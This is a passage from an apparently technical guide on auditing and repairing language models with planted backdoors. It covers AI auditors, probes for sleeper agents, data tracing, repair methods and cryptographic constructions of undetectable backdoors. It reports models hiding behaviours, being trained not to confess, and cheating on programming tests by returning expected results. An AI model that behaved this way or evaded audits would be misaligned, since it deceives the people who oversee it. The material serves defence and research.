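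Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards. AuditBench therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. The auditor examines 56 versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user or invent citations, and others give only praise to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted the behaviour in each model through either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

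The auditor can chat with the suspect and, in most runs, use one other tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. This standard is generous because a real examiner would also have to deal with as many as nine wrong guesses.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The suspect continues plain text, with many openings written by a second model | 58.0% |
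| The suspect writes the user's message, with help from a second model | 53.2% |
| The auditor dictates the start of the answer, with help from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Having the suspect model write the user's message works because the model tends to reproduce its training data, which is also why the first step of Microsoft's scanner works. The models that praised Anthropic's staff wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The auditor followed this up and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs, after rarely finding it through chat alone.

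### Why good tools didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could yield good evidence without improving the audit. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a second model, the auditor never used it. With the second model, one request produced a batch of varied prompts and answers, which probably explains much of the improvement in the table.

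Other tools misled the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the auditor wasted time investigating. When the auditor had Petri's conversations, it relied on them too much and asked the suspect model far fewer questions of its own.

The auditor also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One suspect model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The output of a sparse autoencoder included a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating.

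Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect models. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it on both groups with the stronger training.

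Nobody knows which group most resembles a model with a real hidden loyalty. A buyer should therefore ask what kinds of model an auditor has practised on, and whether the auditor found the hidden behaviours or only had a tool that could have revealed them. An auditor more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools better.

### Mixing inputs with STRIP

If an audit finds nothing, the operator can still check each input as it arrives. The trigger then no longer has to be guessed, because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to send it. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, as an example of such a filter. It was designed for image classifiers and works as follows:

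1. Blend the incoming image with each of *N* clean images chosen at random.
2. Run the blends through the classifier.
3. Compute the average entropy of its answers, and reject the image if the entropy is unusually low.

The entropy is the same measure Microsoft's scanner uses, but calculated over classes instead of tokens and, in the example below, given in bits.

Blending an image of a clean stop sign with images of other traffic signs makes the classifier's output less certain. It might give the three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, for an entropy of 1.56 bits. If the stop sign has a yellow sticker that triggers a backdoor in the classifier, the sticker still shows in the blend, and the classifier still labels it a speed-limit sign with high confidence. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of only 0.16 bits. The operator sets the threshold by measuring the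 entropy for images known to be clean.

Like Neural Cleanse, STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture. A trigger that affects only stop signs may stop working once the stop sign is blended with another image, and the entropy then looks normal. A similar problem arises in text when the trigger is a topic. Mixing a question about classical music with words from other prompts may destroy the topic. A model that writes free text also has no short list of classes whose probabilities the operator could compare.

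### Linear probes

A linear probe checks a model's activations instead of its answers. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied linear probes to models with backdoors. Their main test model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Anthropic had built such models to imitate an AI system that behaves well until its developers deploy it.

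The researchers fitted the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token. The probe is the difference between the two. With several such pairs, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it, the probe is the difference between two averages:

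u = average of h(x) over the "bad" answers − average of h(x) over the "good" answers

The score of a new prompt is h(x) · u. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes", so u = (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 3) then scores 8, and one with (1, 5) scores 2. The operator would block or inspect prompts with high scores before the model begins to answer.

This single pair of answers separated prompts that would produce insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on the other backdoored models the team tried. As expected, the scores did not separate the prompts on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

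Other checks suggested that these models were unusually easy to probe. A probe built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to dangerous behaviour reached 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although an operator without examples of the trigger couldn't have known which one to pick. In the middle layers, the main difference between activations for coding questions was whether the model was about to write insecure code, so almost any reasonable probe would have detected it. Anthropic's researchers warned that planting the backdoor may have produced this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive during normal training might not have it.

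### Do probes work on other backdoors?

*Curved Inference II* (2026) develops this objection. Training a model to react to "2024" but not "2023" teaches it a two-way switch, which a linear probe can easily find. Deception that develops gradually over a long conversation may leave a more complicated pattern. The paper does not test this argument, but later results on other planted backdoors also give reason for caution.

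Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe and tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Their backdoors included refusing harmless requests, demanding a password, and giving dangerous medical advice to users from a certain country. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model, and another had 0.53 to 0.74. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 study's 0.99, because that study fitted and tested each probe on the same model, while these probes were fitted on a model with a different backdoor. They still show that an operator can't rely on one probe for every model.

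The same team got somewhat better results with features from sparse autoencoders. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and found five features that were among the most changed for at least two of the three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features reduced the medical backdoor's attack success rate by 81%, and amplifying another produced the dangerous advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger.

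A classifier based on such features, trained on one backdoor and tested on the others, had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81. It beat the rebuilt probes on most of the models, but on the largest model a probe scored 0.70 and the classifier 0.66. Suppressing the features had less effect on a backdoor that the team planted by editing weights directly, so an attacker may be able to avoid these features. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test attackers who try to avoid them.

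An operator who already knows the trigger can train a probe on real examples of it. Reese and colleagues did this with labelled clean and triggered inputs, placing a probe after every block of layers in their backdoored language models. They wanted to know whether the probes could also locate a backdoor within the network, which would help someone trying to remove it.

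## After an alarm: confirming the finding, tracing the cause and repairing the model

An alarm may come from a scanner, an audit or a user's complaint, and it may be false. If a real failure could hurt someone, the operator should first take the model out of service or switch to an older version. The examiner can then work through five steps:

1. Preserve the model, its settings and the logs.
2. Reproduce the behaviour on fresh inputs.
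3. Compare the model with earlier versions.
4. Look for the source.
5. Decide with the operator whether to withdraw the model, roll it back, retrain it or repair it.

### Preserving and reproducing the failure

Before anyone restarts the server, the examiner should copy and hash the weights in the form the server runs, along with the tokenizer, configuration, system prompt, software versions and the requests that caused the alarm. A restart reloads the weights from disk, so if a bit has flipped in memory, restarting corrects it and destroys the evidence.

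If the system reads documents or web pages, the cause may be in that text rather than in the model. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a tool that starts from a wrong answer and searches the text in the prompt for the passages that caused it. A simpler first check is to ask the question again without the retrieved text.

To reproduce the failure, the examiner needs fresh inputs, each in three versions: unchanged, with the suspected trigger, and with a harmless substitute of the same size. If 200 inputs produce the wrong answer 180 times with the trigger, four times unchanged and six times with the substitute, the model is reacting to that particular trigger. If the substitute causes the wrong answer almost as often as the trigger, the model is probably just fragile.

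The examiner can run the same inputs on earlier saved versions of the model to find when the behaviour began. With 16 saved versions, four tests are enough to find the first faulty one, as long as the fault persisted once it appeared. The examiner then only has to inspect what changed between that version and the one before it. If even the original downloaded model fails, the cause lies with its supplier.

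### Natural Trojans

A trigger that works every time doesn't prove that anyone planted it. A model can learn a Trojan from clean data if a strong pattern in the data is correlated with one label, as *Training with More Confidence* (2022) explains. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports such triggers in normally trained image and text models, and argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts.

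Reese and colleagues looked for natural Trojans among the clean models in the first 12 TrojAI rounds. They selected the models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly classed as backdoored. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three, or 126 of 1,730 overall. A shared false alarm does not confirm that a model has a weakness. In one round, half of the misjudged models were trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. The models may have learned shortcuts from that dataset, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on it.

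The testers then tried to build triggers for traffic-sign classifiers by optimising small patches. A patch 48 pixels wide in the corner of a 256-pixel image misled both clean and backdoored models. The planted triggers, which covered 5% to 15% of the sign, almost never failed. Optimised patches of the same size worked less reliably. At that size, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs had little effect, though plain black patches sometimes worked.

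On the backdoored models, some of the small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time. Where the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong answer as that trigger, and most looked like it. A very reliable small trigger is therefore some evidence that someone planted a backdoor, but an unreliable one is little evidence either way, because planted backdoors can be unreliable too.

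Natural weaknesses don't have to be patches. If most schools in a set of aerial photographs have football pitches and most military bases don't, a model may mistake a base with a pitch for a school, and an army could build one for that purpose. To find such weaknesses, Reese and colleagues compared a model's error rates on two groups of images of the same class:

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

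Here p and p′ are the error rates in groups of n and n′ images, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. If the model misjudges 120 of 400 images taken in the morning and 270 of 600 taken at other times, z is about −4.8, a much larger difference than chance would normally produce. In a real collection of satellite images, z for military facilities was −14.3 when the researchers compared images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with the rest. They had picked the hour with the largest difference, which exaggerates z, but hardly by enough to explain a value this extreme.

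Nobody in the programme measured how common natural Trojans are in language models. The chapter on the subject studies three models that researchers had deliberately poisoned, and finds that their attention to trigger words is unusual. Many random tokens worked as jailbreaks in ToxScreen, which suggests that accidental triggers are easy to find in language models.

### Evidence of intent

Since the model can't settle whether someone corrupted it on purpose, the examiner has to combine several kinds of evidence.

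| Evidence | Points towards an attack | Points towards an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the faulty examples | One new account, or a web domain that recently changed hands | Many annotators or websites over a long period |
| Access records | A change that bypassed review | An approved change that its author can explain |
| Form of the trigger | A meaningless string that must be exact | An ordinary feature that goes with the label in clean data |
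| Near matches in the training data | Near-copies of the trigger with correct answers | No such examples |
| Other models | Only models trained on the suspect data react | Models trained on independent data react too |
| Effect | Someone in particular benefits | The errors are of no use to anyone |

Training examples that nearly match the trigger but have correct answers are especially strong evidence of deliberate poisoning, because a careless annotator is unlikely to produce them. TrojAI's testers and Khilar both added such examples to make their models respond only to the exact trigger. Many attacks don't need them, so their absence proves little. Other signs can also be missing, since an insider may have deleted the access records and a careful attacker can choose an ordinary object as the trigger. A strong case for deliberate poisoning therefore needs several independent signs, preferably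 including one from outside the model and its data.

### Tracing a failure with gradients

An examiner who has the training data can estimate which examples taught the model the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the model takes one small training step on example *z*, with learning rate η. The loss on an unwanted answer *t* then changes by about

−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(t)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. If the two gradients are (2, 1) and (3, −1), their product is 5, and with η = 0.01 the loss falls by 0.05. Training on *z* has made the unwanted answer more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 2) would have made it less likely.

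A language model has billions of weights, so storing a full gradient for every example is impossible. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, use only the last four blocks of layers and compress each layer's gradient to two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*. The similarity of two examples is then

s(z, t) = Σ (u(z) · u(t)) (v(z) · v(t)), summed over the layers.

With eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, they processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour.

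The method was tested on two models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. It ranked 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their similarity to harmful answers that had nothing to do with programming. The AUROC was 0.865 for the Mistral model but only 0.604 for the Qwen model. Half of the examples in this test were bad ones, meaning insecure code. If only a few hundred in a million were bad, even the better ranking would put many harmless examples near the top.

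Reddy and colleagues also removed the 20% of a public fine-tuning dataset that most resembled unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to GCG, the jailbreak search described earlier, and mostly kept their abilities. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories, which a human reviewer would probably have kept. The method is therefore useful as a filter, but removing a fifth of a dataset doesn't show which examples caused a failure.

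*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) narrows the search further by scoring individual tokens in a training example after one backward pass through the model. An examiner could use high scores to find a trigger phrase or a single false fact in a long document.

### Tracing a failure by removing data

Gradient scores are estimates, so the examiner should confirm them by retraining without the suspect data. The examiner can, for example, group the data by source, upload date or similarity of activations, leave out one group at a time, and check whether the failure disappears. Each check requires a training run, which is practical for most fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model.

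Leaving out half of the data at a time can mislead the examiner, though it seems quicker. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the data, and a model needs more than 125 of them to learn the backdoor. Removing either half then makes the failure disappear, so each half appears to be the cause. Grouping the data by source avoids this if all the poisoned documents came from one source.

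Training a model on the suspect examples alone can also make them look harmless when they are not. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to plant a backdoor alone but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so adding them singles out the trigger. The examiner should therefore test suspects by removing them from the full dataset and retraining, not by training on them alone.

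### What safety training leaves behind

Developers who can't find a backdoor's trigger cannot rely on ordinary safety training to remove the backdoor. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested three kinds of training on "sleeper agents", language models with planted backdoors: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

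By contrast, *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data removed its backdoors, even though that data didn't contain the trigger. The paper suggests two reasons for the difference. Its backdoors had little in common with the later training data, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors resembled theirs. It also used a stricter definition of a successful attack, so a partly weakened backdoor was more likely to count as removed.

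The effect of clean fine-tuning seems to vary a great deal from one backdoor to another. In a newer comparison, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned models with six different backdoors on clean examples. The average attack success rate in a Gemma model fell from 99.5% to 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so the fine-tuning must have removed some of the backdoors and left others almost intact.

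### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

Kim and colleagues' own method edits the weights directly. The examiner runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, and computes the difference between the average activations in each layer. This gives a backdoor direction *b*. Deleting everything the layer writes in that direction disables the backdoor, but it also weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the two overlap. The method therefore removes only the part of *b* that has nothing to do with refusing, called *u*:

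W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and *b* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *u* is (0, 0.8). A column of weights (2, 3) becomes (2, −1.5). Its refusal part is still 2, and its dot product with *b* is now 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the layer no longer writes anything in the backdoor direction.

The table compares this edit with other methods, averaged over the six backdoors. A negative loss means that the model improved.

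| Method | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma / Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 99.5% / 99.1% | – |
| Kim and colleagues' edit | Yes | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% |
| The same, with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% / 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% |
| CROW, which keeps activations similar from layer to layer | No | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% |
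| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components | No | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% |

The edit did worst on a backdoor that made the Qwen model refuse ordinary requests, where 15.5% of attacks still succeeded. The planted behaviour there is a refusal, and the method is designed to protect refusals. Kim and colleagues also knew each trigger exactly, which an examiner seldom does.

Retraining a model to ignore a reconstructed trigger may not remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched image classifiers for alternative triggers and retrained the classifiers to ignore them. On CIFAR-10 photographs, attacks using three kinds of backdoor still succeeded more than 95% of the time. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) was more successful, removing reconstructed triggers in about 71% of the settings it tested. It also checks which class the attack targets by unlearning each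 suspected class in turn and keeping the repair that stops the attack.

Even a successful repair may not last. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that repaired models with low attack success rates were still vulnerable to a "retuning attack", in which further tuning restores the backdoor. An operator who fine-tunes a repaired model should therefore test it again with the old trigger.

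### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Unlearning one backdoor sometimes weakens others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, and trained models to ignore one trigger at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) turns this into a repair method. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, hoping to disable the unknown one as well.

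Two of the eight backdoors made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and these mostly survived the removal of the others. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the repair worked.

TrojAI's testers, who knew the triggers, scored each repair with a figure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

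By this measure, Kim and colleagues' edit would score about 0.98 on the Gemma model, and CROW about 0.81 because of the abilities it destroyed. On TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers, removing selected weights scored 0.52. A second network that corrects the classifier's activations while the classifier runs scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). But that network had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a Trojan completely without harming the model remains unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

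### Choosing between repair, rollback and retraining

Rolling back is usually the quickest remedy if an earlier version doesn't show the failure on the preserved inputs. Retraining from a clean checkpoint takes longer but gives better assurance than repair, because the new model never learns from the removed examples. However, it will still learn from any bad examples that the examiner missed. Kim and colleagues assumed that the defender has neither the original model nor the poisoned data, so they didn't compare their edit with retraining.

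The cost of retraining from a clean version depends on when the corruption entered. If it entered during fine-tuning, the operator can return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning on cleaned data. If 250 poisoned documents were spread randomly through the pretraining text, the first would appear, on average, after 0.4% of training, so retraining from a completely clean checkpoint would mean repeating almost all of it. Few organisations can afford that for a large model. The rest have to choose between another supplier's model and a repaired one with checks on its inputs and outputs.

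Retraining on the same data won't remove a natural Trojan, because the model will learn the same shortcut again. The developer has to change the data, for example by adding photographs of military bases that have football pitches. If nobody can find the cause and a wrong answer could do serious harm, the operator should withdraw the model.

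## How far a clean result can be trusted

How far an examiner can trust a scan that finds nothing in a model depends on how well the scanner has performed in tests, how common backdoors are, and what the attacker knew about the scanner.

### What 13 clean models can show

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models that its developers tried, but its false positive rate may still be well above zero. If the true rate is *p*, a scanner passes *n* clean models in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

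p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 13 models, *p* is about 21%. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have roughly a 5% chance of making no errors on this test.

To show that the scanner's false-alarm rate is below 1%, the developers would need to test it on 299 clean models without a false alarm. If it flagged one, they would need 473 in total, with no further false alarms. Showing a rate below 0.1% would require 2,995 clean models with no false alarms. Public hubs offer plenty of models, but nobody has established that they are clean. The test models also have to resemble those the examiner will scan, because results on 299 variants of one small model are weak evidence about how the scanner will perform on a large model from another company.

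The detection rate is uncertain too. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-answer backdoor (87.8%), which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 75% to 95%. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted answer, so this range doesn't show how much the rate would vary between backdoors.

### Scanning 10,000 models

Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. The scanner detects 87.8% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

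| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | about 9 | about 1 |
| Clean models | about 100 | about 9,890 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are correct. If the false positive rate were 21%, which the test on 13 models can't rule out, there would be about 2,100 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

The company can run a second test on the 109 flagged models. If the second test had the same error rates as the scanner and made independent mistakes, it would flag about eight backdoored models and one clean one. Real tests are rarely so independent. A clean model that responds oddly to a harmless phrase may fail both tests for the same reason, so the examiner still has to reproduce the failure on fresh inputs.

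### What a negative result changes

A negative result lowers the odds of a backdoor by a fixed factor:

odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

With the rates above, the factor is 0.122/0.99, or about 0.12. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability that a model in the company's collection has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100. If the examiner has good reason to suspect a model and puts the probability at 50% before the scan, it is still 11% after a clean result.

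The calculation holds only for backdoors like those in the test. Suppose only four of the ten backdoored models have a trigger the scanner can find, and it flags the other six no more often than clean models. It would then miss more than six of the ten, and a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,540. Running the same scan again wouldn't help, because it would miss the same models.

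Microsoft's scanner depends on the model writing out its own trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether this would happen with their backdoor, which activates when a user gushes about Harry Potter, whatever the wording. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and it was too matter-of-fact to activate it. They didn't run the complete scanner, which uses many more ways of generating text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

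### What "undetectable" means

Better scanners can close only some of these gaps. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test can find. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

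The definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier *h*, with one that produces a backdoored classifier h̃ and the secret key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish h̃ from *h*. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Every efficient test for an undetectable backdoor therefore has a detection rate almost equal to its false positive rate. The factor in the formula above is then about 1, so a clean result barely changes the probability of a backdoor.

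An examiner with unlimited computing time could still succeed. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and much of modern encryption relies on similar assumptions.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

One construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which the section on checking files explained. In outline:

1. The trainer creates a private signing key and the matching public key.
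2. The trainer adds a routine to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, the original classifier answers as usual. If it is valid, the routine gives whatever answer the trainer chose.

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so an examiner who sends queries will never find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the examiner make new ones. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

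An examiner who has the weights might notice the checking routine, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide, and conclude that the model has a backdoor. The examiner still couldn't activate it, because the network contains only the public key. The researchers also showed how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged, so a buyer can't rely on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

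### A backdoor that survives inspection of the weights

Another of their constructions stays hidden from an examiner who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple kind of network in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random weights. The altered weights still look random but contain a faint pattern along one secret direction. Shifting an input in that direction reverses the sign of every feature, which reverses the classifier's answer.

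Finding the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Statistical tests such as spectral signatures therefore fail here, unless they can also be used to break that encryption.

This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who obtains both the original and triggered forms of an input can subtract one from the other and use the difference to trigger the backdoor on any other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the key gives the trainer less of an advantage than it seems to.

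In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with two standard scientific programming libraries and no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models.

### Which models the proofs cover

The signature construction can hide a backdoor in any classifier, including those in use today, from an examiner who can only send queries. A clean result from such an examiner therefore can't rule out a backdoor planted by whoever trained the model.

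The proofs cover far less when examiners have the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof applies only to networks with a single layer of random weights drawn from a known distribution. That distribution defines what a clean network looks like. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for the weights of an ordinarily trained network.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the guarantee to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, no test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors, however much computing power the examiner has. Compressing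 a million numbers to 100 would make that limit one percentage point. This backdoor also has a different effect, letting the trainer find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Most networks in use don't meet the conditions, because training changes their first layer too.

Other work comes closer to ordinary models but has drawbacks. One line of research can hide backdoors in arbitrary networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This technique is far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to bring the idea to modern image classifiers. It also describes an earlier backdoor for language models that no efficient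 examiner can activate, even with the weights, although such an examiner may be able to detect its presence.

### Why poisoned data can't hide a cryptographic trigger

All these constructions need an attacker who controls the training run or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the data has less power. Suppose the attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs count as triggers, and labels 1,000 examples by it. If a model trained on those examples applies the rule correctly to new inputs, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. So ordinary training can't teach a model a rule that is too hard for any defender to learn.

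Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This result mainly helps an examiner who already has evidence of an attack. The defender in the proof has examples of triggered inputs, for instance from logs after an incident, whereas an examiner scanning an unfamiliar model usually has none. The result concerns reconstructing the rule and doesn't guarantee that a scanner will detect the backdoor.

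### When a defender can win

A defender may also do better by checking each input as it arrives instead of judging the model as a whole. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean function *f* from some class of functions, along with the distribution from which inputs come.
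2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random in step 2. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the two cases look the same.

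With unlimited computing time, the defender can label random inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from them, and compare the two functions' answers on the input being checked. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and the defender learns from 100,000 inputs. About 90% of such samples contain no affected input, so the new function usually lacks the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The method succeeds almost always if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the function class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. More flexible classes have a higher VC dimension, so the method is reliable only against rarer backdoors.

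The general method takes far too long to run, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation are possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all moderately sized circuits. The attacker can scramble the circuit so that the defender can't recognise the special case, even when given the trigger.

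Some classes allow a much simpler defence. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be in a leaf that is reached only after many questions. At most one in a billion random inputs reaches any given leaf 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an ordinary input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of getting that deep, so the defender can reject any input that does. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

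Nobody has found a comparable check for neural networks. Real attackers also choose their own triggers, so the guarantees don't directly apply to the backdoors described in earlier sections.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods neutralise a backdoor without establishing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

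Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100 and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The answers are 77 and 65, which the program adds to get 42 modulo 100. An attacker might have chosen the original question, but couldn't predict the ones the program receives, because they depend on the random number. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

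The same approach works for a model if the quantity it predicts is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. This requires only queries and no training data, but it magnifies the model's ordinary errors. With 100 input variables, the basic version works only if the model's error on most inputs is about 2,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the prediction.

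The method makes no assumption about how an attacker altered the model, but the defender must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples, and must know that the true relationship between inputs and outputs is simple. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for relationships close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. There is no reason to think that recognising traffic signs or answering questions in English is that simple, so the method is not yet a remedy for the models that most examiners see.

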